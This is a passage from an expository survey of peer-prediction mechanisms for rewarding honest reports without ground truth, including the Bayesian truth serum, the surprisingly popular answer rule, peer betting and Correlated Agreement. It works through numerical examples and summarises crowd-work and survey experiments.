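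The players earn a dollar for a match and nothing otherwise. If Bob is honest, he says "yes" in states 1 and 2, where he gives "yes" a probability of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, and "no" in state 3, where he knows that is the answer. When Alice knows that the answer is "no", she gives state 2 a probability of 0.35/0.60 = 0.58. Bob would say "yes" in that state, so she says "yes" too. She now says "yes" in every state, and Bob's best response is to do the same. Both therefore say "yes" even in state 3, where both know that the answer is "no". The question asked for the most likely answer (the mode), but with two possible answers, asking for the median fails in the same way. Waggoner and Chen add that the example can be made as bad as one likes, with players who always say "yes" although the answer is almost always "no".

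The reasoning does reach the common-knowledge answer if the designer asks for a mean and pays according to the squared distance between reports. Each player's best response is then the average report she expects from the other. If "yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, an honest Bob reports 0.47 in states 1 and 2, and he reports 1 in state 3. Alice's best response is 0.47 in state 1 and 0.69 otherwise. Bob's best response to that is 0.57 in states 1 and 2, and 0.69 in state 3. After two more rounds, his reports are 0.59 and 0.62, and both players' reports converge on 0.60.

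Waggoner and Chen find this encouraging for tasks such as counting the cells in a microscope image. But in this example, 0.60 is the prior, so the designer learns nothing from Alice, even though she knew the answer in every state.

### How people play

Waggoner and Chen do not claim that real players reason this way. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the Mechanical Turk experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,988 workers played 861 games. It was the first controlled test of whether people settle on an equilibrium of a peer-prediction mechanism and, if so, which one.

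The workers played children trick-or-treating at a house of one of two equally likely types. Each child secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears, and the chance of M&M's was 20% at one type of house and 70% at the other. Each child then told a clown which candy they had received, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' past claims. Workers earned a dollar for taking part plus their average payment per round, which was between $0.10 and $1.50.

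Gao and colleagues compared four peer-prediction schemes against a flat payment. They used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the candies they received and the claims they made. A simpler method of classifying games gave almost the same results.

| Payment per round | Expected payment if all are honest | Uninformative play by the end | Honest play by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
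| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears, $0.10 or $0.30 for no match | $0.91 | About 46% of games on "M&M's" | At most 5% of games |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for no match | $0.98 | 36% of games on "gummy bears" | Under 4% of games |
| Four players, with no equilibrium where all make the same claim | $0.90 | 11% of games on random claims, under 5% on a three-to-one split | No games |
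| Four players, $0.15 each if all make the same claim | $0.50 | Under 2% of games on "M&M's" | No games |
| Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two thirds of players honest throughout |

The second scheme is output agreement with a small consolation payment. Honesty is an equilibrium because whichever candy a player receives, a peer is most likely to have received the same kind. But each player's candy is private, and the only relevant common knowledge is that 55% of all candies are gummy bears. Many groups settled on reporting gummy bears, and players explained in the exit survey that they did so because others were more likely to have received them.

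The last two peer-prediction schemes discouraged players from all giving the same answer by making it harder or less profitable, but did not make them honest. Under the fourth scheme, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they could have expected from answering honestly.

Everyone's candy was equally informative, so peer prediction can fail even when no agent knows more than the others. But the flat payment had three advantages in this experiment: the game was repeated, honesty took no effort, and the players who received the flat payment played alone, so they had no peers to learn a convention from. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more work than strategic behaviour, and they propose reshuffling the groups every round in future tests.

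There is little other evidence to set against this result. Lehmann judges the evidence that such mechanisms make people more truthful "limited and generally weak", and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Many are too complicated to explain to participants, so experimenters often just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This makes answers slightly but consistently more accurate. It would work equally well with no mechanism behind it, provided people believed the claim.

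Lehmann gives more weight to a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, who explained the payments in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could do an extra, unpaid task to see a marble drawn from it. Those whose payment depended on other participants' answers did the extra task more often than those on a flat fee, but less often than those paid for guessing correctly.

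## State capitals: rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg usually also know that they are outnumbered, like the experts who answer Maine. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues used the same comparison to work out which answer is correct.

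### An answer and a forecast

Under the truth serum, each agent gives her own answer and predicts what share of agents will give each answer. She receives the sum of two scores.

- The answer score for answer k is ln(x_k / ȳ_k), where x_k is the share of agents who gave that answer and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the shares that agents predicted for it.
- The forecast score is α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j), where y_j is the share she predicted for answer j and α is a positive weight that the designer chooses.

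The forecast score is a version of the logarithmic rule. It is zero if her forecast is exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose again that 20% of a large crowd say Maine is the state closest to Africa and the rest say Florida. The experts predict these shares correctly, but the guessers predict that only 2% will say Maine. The geometric mean of the forecasts for Maine is 0.20^0.2 × 0.02^0.8 ≈ 0.0317, so Maine scores ln(0.20/0.0317) ≈ +1.84. The geometric mean for Florida is 0.941, so Florida scores ln(0.80/0.941) ≈ −0.16. An expert therefore earns about two points more by saying Maine, even though 80% of the crowd says Florida. A guesser would also have earned more by saying Maine, but she doesn't know that because she expects hardly anybody to say it.

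The expert's advantage depends on what the guessers predict. If they give Maine a share of q and the experts still predict 20%, the difference between the two answer scores is

0.8 × [ln((1 − q)/q) − ln 4],

which falls to zero at q = 0.20.

| Guessers' forecast for Maine | Answer score, Maine | Answer score, Florida | Expert's gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1.84 | −0.16 | +2.00 |
| 10% | +0.55 | −0.09 | +0.65 |
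| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.32 | +0.11 | −0.43 |

The truth serum pays the expert because Maine is more popular than the guessers think, not because she is right about geography. If everybody knows that a fifth of people say Maine, she gains nothing by answering Maine, as she gained nothing under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues when the share was known. If the question has become a famous trick and the guessers overestimate how many people have heard the answer, she does better to say Florida.

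The original figures of 20% and 2% fit a simple story. Suppose everyone starts by giving Maine a 12% chance of being closest. If it is, 20% of people will know and say so, and if it isn't, nobody will say Maine. An expert is certain of Maine and forecasts 20%. A guesser takes her own ignorance as slight evidence against Maine, lowers its chance to 10%, and forecasts a tenth of 20%, or 2%. She would forecast 20% only if she were sure the answer was Maine, in which case she would say Maine herself, so the expert's advantage cannot disappear in this story. For it to disappear, guessers would have to know that some people say Maine and think those people are wrong, as with a well-known minority opinion.

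The truth serum also helps with the expert who knows how tempting Florida is. She lied under the earlier mechanism because she expected only one peer in ten to say Maine. Under the truth serum, she is honest as long as she expects the guessers to forecast that less than 10% of people will say Maine. She probably does expect that, because she knows how obvious Florida looks to other people.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

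The proof assumes that agents share a common prior, which the designer doesn't need to know. It also assumes that the crowd is too large for one agent to shift the averages, that signals are independent given the true distribution of opinion, and that different signals lead to different beliefs about that distribution.

Call the true distribution ω, and suppose everyone else is honest. The share of agents who give answer k is then p(k|ω), and a peer with signal j forecasts p(k|j). Bayes' rule gives

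p(k|ω) / p(k|j) = p(ω|j, k) / p(ω|j).

The agent's answer score is the logarithm of the left side, averaged over her peers. The right side is the factor by which adding answer k to the peer's information raises the probability of the true distribution, ω. Only the numerator on the right side depends on her report, so her answer score is a logarithmic score for a forecast of ω that combines her report with a peer's signal. She maximises it by reporting her real signal.

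With α = 1, the scores add up to zero whatever the agents do, so the group can't earn more by following a convention than by being honest. In the hotel example, the agents could earn more by all reporting l. There are still other equilibria, such as one in which every agent swaps "Maine" and "Florida" in both her answer and her forecast.

Small groups are a problem, because the number of agents the serum needs depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, credits Witkowski and Parkes with a solution for questions with two answers. Their robust version needs only three agents:

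1. The designer takes one peer's forecast y for Maine.
2. If the agent says Maine, the designer raises this forecast by y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller. If she says Florida, the designer lowers it by the same amount.
3. The designer scores the adjusted forecast against a second peer's answer with the quadratic rule, and scores the agent's own forecast separately in the same way.

If the first peer is a guesser who forecasts 2%, the expert can change this to 4% by answering Maine or to 0% by answering Florida. She thinks the real figure is 20%, so she prefers 4% and says Maine. Riley, and later Zhang and Chen, extended the approach to small groups and questions with more than two answers.

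### Which answer is right?

Even if the truth serum works perfectly, 80% of the crowd will say Florida, because that is what they believe. The payments get people to answer honestly, but the designer still has to decide which answer is right.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predict. In the Africa example, the average forecast for Maine is 5.6% and the actual share is 20%, so the rule selects Maine. The rule involves no payments and assumes that people answer and forecast honestly.

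To explain why it works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and one where it is not. Most people would say "yes" in either world, but more would in the first. Voters know roughly what share would say "yes" in each world, but not which world they live in, so their forecasts fall between the two shares. The actual vote matches the share for the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, so "yes" gets fewer votes than people predict and "no" gets more.

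They compare Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, in a model where voters reason perfectly.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the capital, before anyone's private knowledge | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if it is the capital | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if it is not | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of "yes" and "no" voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
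| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" and "no" voters | 86% and 71% | 50% and 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both cities, and the responses differ only in people's predictions of how others will vote. Since the two questions have different right answers, no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove that this limitation is general.

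"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" proves that when a question has two possible answers, ideal voters always underestimate the vote for the correct one, unless everybody votes for it. This holds even when the majority is wrong. An answer can be unpopular whether or not it is true, as long as it is more popular when it is true.

With more than two answers, several can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then use a longer formula that also accounts for how the supporters of each answer predict the votes for the others. The formula requires the people who vote for an answer to give it a higher probability than anybody else does. Suppose some people vote for answer 1 with 40% confidence, while others vote for answer 2 with 55% confidence and give answer 1 the remaining 45%. If answer 1 is correct, the formula can select answer 2, because answer 2's supporters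 give answer 1 a higher probability than its own supporters do.

### How well the rule worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items across seven studies, in which 220 people took part.

| Participants | Questions |
|---|---|
| 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people at MIT, in three separate studies | Whether each of the 50 states has its largest city as its capital |
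| 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 true-or-false trivia statements |
| 25 dermatologists | Whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant |
| 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students, in two separate studies | Whether each of 90 artworks cost more than $30,000 |

The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The reduction in errors was 48% for the state capitals and 14% for the trivia. In the studies that also asked people how confident they were, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also led to 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

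The researchers chose many of these questions because the majority was likely to get them wrong. In 33 of the 50 states, the largest city is not the capital. For the trivia, they used pilot surveys to select statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half. This was a good way to test whether the rule could overturn a mistaken majority, but the rule would probably reduce errors less on questions picked at random.

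The experiments also don't show whether the truth serum makes people honest, because nobody's pay depended on their truth serum score. The business students received only feedback, the Mechanical Turk workers received a flat $5, and the students in the other two state-capital studies could win bonuses for accuracy against the real answers.

The art studies show another way a majority can be wrong. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who does not recognise a painting sensibly guesses that it is cheap too. When a whole panel does this, the vote counts the same background knowledge once for every member. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

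In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) repeated the state-capital test with 89 people and added 500 school-level science statements. The methods made the following numbers of errors on their data.

| Method | 50 state capitals | 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Side with the higher average confidence | 11 | 90 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 7 | 81 |
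| Side that better predicted the crowd's average estimate | 2 | 79 |

The surprisingly popular rule again does much better than majority vote on the capitals. Its lead over methods based on confidence is smaller on the science statements, where people who are wrong tend to be less sure of themselves. The rule can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one, as it did for one of the 17 states whose largest city is the capital.

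The last method in the table uses forecasts to decide whom to trust. People who answered correctly were usually better at predicting what the rest of the crowd would say. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, had already used such predictions to find experts without any record of their past performance. But the link between predicting the crowd and answering correctly was weaker for harder questions. On the easiest science statements, predicting the crowd's average one percentage point more accurately was associated with a 0.85-point higher chance of being right. On the two hardest levels, the increases were 0.48 and 0.57 points.

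### When the forecasts mislead

Experts may overestimate how many other people know the answer. In the Africa example, where the guessers forecast that 2% of people will say Maine, the experts could forecast 90% and the rule would still narrowly select Maine. But if the guessers forecast 5%, the rule selects Florida once the experts' average forecast exceeds 80%, and if the guessers forecast 10%, it does so once the experts' average exceeds 60%. People who have known a fact since childhood could easily overestimate its fame by that much. The truth serum is less sensitive to this mistake because it uses the geometric mean of the forecasts. With forecasts of 90% from experts and 2% from guessers, Maine still scores 1.54 and Florida 0.25.

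Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can also fail on very easy questions. Suppose 97% of people correctly say that Paris is the capital of France, and the other 3% misread the question. If people predict 99% agreement on average, the surprisingly popular answer is that Paris is not the capital. Ideal voters would have allowed for misreadings, but real people may not bother to distinguish between 97% and 99%.

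If hardly anyone knows the answer, the signal can be too small to detect. Suppose only 1% of the crowd say Maine and the guessers, who have no reason to think carefully about such small numbers, predict 2%. Florida is then surprisingly popular, and under the truth serum an expert who foresees this scores higher by saying Florida. A sample of 30 people would probably include no experts.

People who know nothing about a question may also predict an even split. Prelec and colleagues found that the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia statements, compared with 22% of the items in their other studies. When the average prediction is 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer, so the rule had few chances to improve on majority voting. They also accept that if the available evidence is misleading, the rule will select the answer that best fits it.

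### When people want their own answer to win

Agents may care more about the group's decision than about their pay. Riley considers three judges at a debate between Harvard students and prison inmates. Each judge has a 40% chance of favouring Harvard if Harvard is better and a 10% chance if the inmates are. If the two teams are equally likely to be better, majority vote picks the right winner about two times in three, and the surprisingly popular rule does so about three times in four.

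But a judge who wants Harvard to win can predict that none of the others will support it, which lowers the average forecast and makes Harvard's support look more surprising. A judge who wants the inmates to win can predict that all the others will support Harvard. If all three judges exaggerate this way and one supports Harvard, its average forecast is 67%, its actual support is 33%, and it loses. If two support Harvard, its average forecast is 33%, its actual support is 67%, and it wins. The predictions add no information, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

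Riley proves that this problem is hard to avoid. As long as nobody predicts exactly 0% or 100%, a rule always agrees with majority vote if it treats the two answers and all the agents alike, involves no chance, and gives agents who want their own opinion to win no reason to misreport, whatever they believe about the others. Rules that involve chance can make some use of predictions, but in Riley's numerical search, majority vote was more accurate than all of them.

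Truth serum scores are also easy to manipulate if the designer uses them to choose an answer. Someone who wants Maine to lose can answer Maine and give an absurd forecast. Her penalty has no limit, so it can lower the average score of everyone who answered Maine. She loses money, but that deters her only if she cares enough about the payment.

Riley's compromise is to use the median prediction, which a few extreme forecasts cannot move far. Let x be the share of agents who support an answer and m the median prediction of that share. The rule selects the answer if

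x + λ(½ − m) > ½,

where λ determines how much the predictions count. In the Africa example, with λ = 0.8, Maine gets 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.584 and wins. If the guessers predicted more than 12.5%, it would lose, so this rule is more reluctant to overturn a majority than the surprisingly popular rule. In Riley's simulations with half the agents honest and half strategic, it made 25–50% fewer mistakes than majority vote. If everyone is strategic, it becomes majority vote.

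### Estimating who the experts are

The surprisingly popular rule gives every vote the same weight. If the same people answer many questions, their answers and predictions also contain information about who knows more. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) estimates the right answers and each person's expertise together, without an answer key.

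Their model starts from the two possible worlds. Each person receives a signal, votes for the answer that the signal makes more likely, and predicts other people's votes, with some random error in both the vote and the prediction. Expertise is a number I between 0 and 1 that raises the chance of receiving the correct signal from p to p + I(1 − p). On a question where an ordinary person has a 40% chance of receiving the correct signal, someone with I = 0.5 has a 70% chance. A computer then searches for the answers, signal probabilities and levels of expertise that best explain the votes and predictions.

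McCoy and Prelec do not let expertise fall below zero. If they did, and a small group were right every time while the majority was wrong, the model might assign the small group negative expertise, meaning that its members tend to receive wrong signals.

McCoy and Prelec applied their model to the 490 items from the seven studies. When it took one question at a time, it made 27% fewer errors than majority vote, and its answers did not differ significantly from the surprisingly popular ones. Combining questions improved accuracy further, but only slightly except in two of the state-capital studies. The model's estimates of people's expertise had a correlation of 0.79 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.74 for a rival model that assumes the consensus is correct. When McCoy and Prelec removed the predictions from their model, its conclusions were almost the same as those of a majority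 vote.

The model assumes that everyone knows the prior probability of each answer and how common each signal is in each world. McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that this is not quite true. For example, knowing how rare a disease is helps a doctor diagnose it, but patients may not know this. The model also allows only one signal for each answer, so it cannot distinguish someone who says Maine because she measured the distance from someone who says Maine because she remembers a quiz.

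### Betting against an announced figure

Asking for predictions doubles the number of questions, and few survey participants would understand a logarithm of a ratio of shares. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, offer a simpler scheme for yes-or-no questions. Before anyone answers, the designer announces the share e of people expected to say "yes". If the actual share turns out to be r, the payments are

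- π(r − e) for each person who says "yes"
- π(e − r) for each person who says "no",

where π sets the size of the stakes. The designer cancels all the bets if the answers are unanimous.

Agents need only a common expectation e, not a full common prior. Someone whose signal is "yes" thinks "yes" will be more common than e, so she expects to make money by answering "yes." This payment rule is similar to the truth serum's answer score, except that the designer supplies the forecast.

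In the version of the Africa question where the share of experts is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the designer announces 20% for Maine. An expert expects 25% of agents to answer Maine, so she bets on it and earns an average of five cents per dollar of π. A guesser expects 18.75%, so he bets against Maine and earns an average of 1.25 cents. But an expert who knows how tempting Florida is expects only 10%, so she also bets against Maine. Announcing 5% would fix this if guessers expected 2%, but the designer would have to know what they expected. The truth serum gets this information by asking the agents.

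In Baillon and colleagues' first experiment, the one with marbles described earlier, paying people for correct guesses increased the share who did the extra task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two thirds of that increase.

Their second experiment was a health survey during the pandemic, with questions such as whether participants had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue the day before. The researchers announced the previous week's figure and let participants bet on whether the new one would be higher. More participants admitted to breaking the guidelines than when paid a flat fee, and the researchers ruled out the mention of the earlier figure as the cause. Greater honesty should produce more admissions when the truth is slightly embarrassing, but nobody could check who had kept their distance.

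## Crowd workers who make different kinds of error

The truth serum requires people to predict what others will say, and peer betting requires a figure for them to bet against. A designer with many similar questions needs neither, because the reports themselves show how common each answer is. Paid crowd work often involves many similar questions. For example, one worker may check hundreds of photographs for unsafe content, with several workers checking each photograph.

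### Agreement beyond chance

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) credits the first mechanism of this kind to Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Their payment rule is for tasks with two possible answers. In its simplest version, it has two parts:

1. A worker earns a point if she and her peer give the same label to a photograph they have both checked.
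2. She loses a point if her label for a second photograph is the same as her peer's label for a third.

The second part subtracts the agreement the two workers would reach by chance. Suppose 20% of the photographs are unsafe and each worker judges 90% of them correctly. An honest worker then labels 26% of photographs "unsafe", and the expected payments are as follows.

| Worker's behaviour | Peer's behaviour | Chance of agreeing on the same photograph | Chance of agreeing on different photographs | Expected payment |
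|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.820 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Always says "safe" | Always says "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "safe" | Honest | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Reverses every label | Honest | 0.180 | 0.385 | −0.205 |

If a share *a* of the photographs is unsafe and the two workers are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, honest workers each earn 2a(1 − a)(2p − 1)(2q − 1) on average. This is positive whenever both workers are right more than half the time, so the designer doesn't need to know any of the three numbers. The average payment also rises with *p*, which gives a worker a reason to look carefully.

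Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if workers treat all their tasks alike, no equilibrium pays more than the one where everyone makes an effort and reports honestly. Workers could earn just as much if they all reversed every label, but that would be an odd convention. The profitable conventions from the trick-or-treat experiment, such as always reporting gummy bears, would earn nothing here.

The rule also keeps some poor observers honest. The unobservant hotel guest in the earlier example lied because, even after a high experience, she thought her peer had only a 0.28 chance of reporting one too. Under the new rule, she compares 0.28 with 0.25, the share of all stays that are high. If she reports h, she expects to gain 0.28 from agreement about this hotel and lose 0.25 in the penalty for another, a net gain of 0.03. If she reports l, she expects to gain 0.72 and lose 0.75, a net loss of 0.03,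 so she reports h.

A few trusted workers can help too. In the ESP Game, one trusted player in a thousand was too few to break a convention of typing "a". Here the convention pays zero, so even a tiny chance of meeting an honest peer makes honest work pay more than the convention. Dasgupta and Ghosh stress that the designer doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are. But the payments must still cover the workers' effort. If one peer in a thousand is honest, honest work earns about 0.0002 points per photograph, so the designer would have to pay about $49 per point to cover one cent's worth of effort.

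### More than two answers

When a task has more than two possible answers, rewarding workers for identical answers can discourage precise ones. Suppose workers label faces as "joyful", "happy" or "sad". Two workers who look at the same face often disagree about whether it is joyful or happy, but rarely confuse either with sad.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe such patterns with a table they call the Delta matrix. Its entry for signals i and j is

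Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that one worker receives i and the other receives j for the same task, and P(i)P(j) is the same probability for two unrelated tasks. A positive entry means that the two signals go together more often than chance would predict. Suppose 30% of signals are "joyful", 30% are "happy" and 40% are "sad", and the matrix is as follows.

| | Joyful | Happy | Sad |
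|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Happy | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Sad | −0.07 | −0.07 | +0.14 |

If the designer pays only for identical answers, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.20. But a worker who sees a joyful face earns more by saying "happy", because that answer is more strongly associated with her peer's. If both workers call every joyful face "happy", each earns 0.28, and the designer can no longer tell the two emotions apart.

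Shnayder and colleagues prove that paying for identical answers works when one agent's receiving a signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. They find that grades on a large online course platform do not satisfy this condition. If one student would give an essay a 4, another is presumably more likely than usual to give it a 3.

Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, rewards answers that go together, even if they are not identical. A worker earns a point if her answer and her peer's answer to a shared task have a positive entry in the matrix. She loses a point if her answer to one task and her peer's answer to a different task have a positive entry. In the example, "joyful" and "happy" now count as agreement.

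A worker's expected payment is a sum of entries from the Delta matrix, and her strategy and her peer's determine which entries it includes. Honest workers earn the largest possible sum, which contains all the positive entries and no negative ones. A worker who ignores her signal earns nothing, because her sum includes whole columns of the matrix and each column adds up to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism informed truthful if no set of strategies pays more than honesty and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the signal. Honesty can still tie with other strategies that use the signal. In the example, workers earn 0.28 whether they report honestly or call every joyful face "happy". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* gives a condition that rules out such ties, which is that no two rows and no two columns may have the same pattern of positive and negative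 entries. The rows for "joyful" and "happy" have the same pattern, so workers earn nothing extra for using the more precise word.

The designer needs to know only which entries are positive, and can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks. Workers cannot gain by distorting the estimate, since an accurate one already gives honest workers the largest possible sum. Workers also submit only their answers. Shnayder and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over methods like the truth serum, because asking for forecasts is awkward and people reason badly about probabilities.

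### Questions that are not alike

The penalty measures chance agreement correctly only if the tasks are alike. A mapping service might ask its users whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in. The usual answers to these questions differ, so how often answers to two of them match is a poor estimate of how often answers to the third would match by chance.

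In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) give an example with three yes-or-no questions. Under Correlated Agreement, two honest users each lose an average of 0.08 points per question, while a user who always answers "no" gains about 0.15 when paired with an honest peer. They fix this by comparing each pair of answers with how often that pair would occur across the other questions, instead of on two copies of the same question.

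They tested this in simulations using reports from a popular maps platform that covered about 20,885 combinations of US region, type of business and question. When 80% of simulated users were honest and 20% followed some other simple strategy, honest reporting earned more than the other strategy under the repaired mechanism. Two rival mechanisms that score each question separately, including a version of the peer truth serum, sometimes paid more for random answers than for honest ones. The simulations assumed that the platform's reports were the users' real signals and that all users were alike. They did not test how people would respond to the payments.

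### Why the workers have to be alike

Correlated Agreement uses one matrix for all workers, which assumes that every pair of workers' answers is related in the same way. When a question has only two possible answers, this assumption does little harm. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs only a positive correlation between every pair of workers' signals, and workers with different error rates meet this condition if they all do better than chance.

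Workers can also differ in what their answers mean. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a class of students who grade one another's essays. Some students are accurate, some give only As and Es, and a few contrarians give good essays bad grades and vice versa. An A from a student who gives only As and Es may correspond to a B from an accurate student, while an A from a contrarian corresponds to an E. No single matrix describes how grades correspond for every pair of students.

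Radanovic and Faltings showed in 2015 that if workers differ and the designer does not know how their signals are distributed, no minimal mechanism can give all of them a strict reason to be honest. The Africa question is a single-task example of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues start from the 2015 result, keep the mechanism minimal, and use reports on many tasks to learn how the workers differ.

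The direct approach would be to estimate a separate matrix for every pair of workers. With 269 workers, the number in one dataset, there are 36,046 pairs, and few of them will have done enough of the same tasks. If the designer sorts the workers into 40 groups, there are only 820 matrices to estimate, including one per group for pairs of workers within it.

Their mechanism works in three stages:

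1. It groups workers who make similar errors. One way is to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer when each answer is correct. Another is to compare how two workers' reports relate to those of a third.
2. For each pair of groups, it estimates which answers go together more often than chance would predict.
3. It pays each worker as in Correlated Agreement, but uses the matrix for her group and her peer's group.

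An example from the paper has four workers and two possible answers. We can imagine them judging whether headlines are offensive, with Ann and Ben in one political community and Cara and Dev in another. The diagonal entries of each pair's Delta matrix are listed below, and the other two entries have the opposite sign.

| Pair | Diagonal entries | Average for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | +0.15 | +0.15 |
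| Cara and Dev | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Ann and Cara | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ben and Dev | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Ann and Dev | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.05 | −0.10 |

If the mechanism rewards identical answers, an honest Ann expects +0.30 with Ben, −0.30 with Cara and −0.10 with Dev. Her average is −0.03, so she would do better to ignore the headlines. If the mechanism instead rewards opposite answers between the groups, she expects +0.30, +0.30 and +0.10, or +0.23 on average.

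These payments reward workers for giving informative answers, even if the answers are wrong. Someone who is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can earn as much as someone who is always right, because the mechanism learns to reverse her answers.

### How approximate the guarantee is

Members of a group are never exactly alike, and the designer has only estimates of the group matrices. Agarwal and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version of informed truthfulness. No set of strategies can earn a worker more than ε₁ + ε₂ above what she earns when everyone is honest, where

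- ε₁ is the clustering error, the largest total difference between a pair of workers' matrix and the matrix for their groups
- ε₂ is the learning error, the largest total difference between a group matrix and its estimate.

Workers also earn strictly more by being honest than by ignoring the signal, as long as each honest worker would earn more than ε₁ + ε₂ if the designer knew every pair's matrix. More data can reduce the learning error, but reducing the clustering error requires more groups, which need more data.

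In the headline example, each of the four entries for Ann and Cara differs by 0.05 from the group average, so ε₁ is 0.20, nearly as much as the 0.23 Ann earns by being honest. But the payments depend only on which entries are positive, and the group averages have the right sign for every pair. If the designer knows these averages, Ann cannot gain by lying. The bound can therefore greatly overstate the gain from lying.

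Agarwal and colleagues measured the clustering error on eight sets of crowdsourced labels.

| Task | Workers | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate websites for adult content | 269 | 4 |
| Judge the sentiment of tweets | 83 | 2 |
| Assess websites for copyright infringement | 10 | 3 |
| Identify breeds of dog | 109 | 4 |
| Classify facial expressions | 27 | 4 |
| Rate the relevance of search results | 766 | 4 |
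| Decide whether a response to another task was spam | 150 | 2 |
| Decide whether a waterbird is a duck | 53 | 2 |

They set the number of groups at 5% to 15% of the number of workers. At 15%, the most an average worker could gain by lying was less than 20% of her expected payment and less than 5% of the maximum payment. These figures use a tighter bound than ε₁, one that counts only the entries where the group matrix has the wrong sign.

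The results are encouraging, but they are averages, so an unusual worker in a badly fitting group could gain more by lying. The researchers also used the correct answers to work out each worker's confusion matrix, and a designer who needs peer prediction would not have those answers. They did not measure the learning error, because too few workers had done the same tasks. That error could be large when there are many possible answers. In one of their methods, the number of tasks that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to four multiplies it by 128. Finally, the workers were not being paid under this mechanism, so the study shows how much they could have gained by lying but not whether they would have tried.

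### Keeping weak workers out

A simpler response to unequal ability is to discourage less able workers from taking part. In 2013, Witkowski and three colleagues proposed a mechanism to do this by penalising disagreement.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, and a worker gains a dollar if she matches her peer and loses a dollar if she doesn't. If her peer is right 90% of the time, she earns an average of 64 cents if she is also right 90% of the time, but only 8 cents if she is right 55% of the time. If answering takes ten cents' worth of effort, the second worker does better not to answer.

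The designer doesn't have to estimate anyone's errors this way, but loses whatever the weaker workers know, which can be a lot if there are many of them and their errors are independent. The designer must also be able to take money from workers, or deduct it from a deposit or a fee.

### Correcting for a peer's errors

Another response is to keep every worker and correct for errors in the peer reports used to score them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, treat a peer's report as a noisy copy of the ground truth. They borrow the correction from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on unreliable labels.

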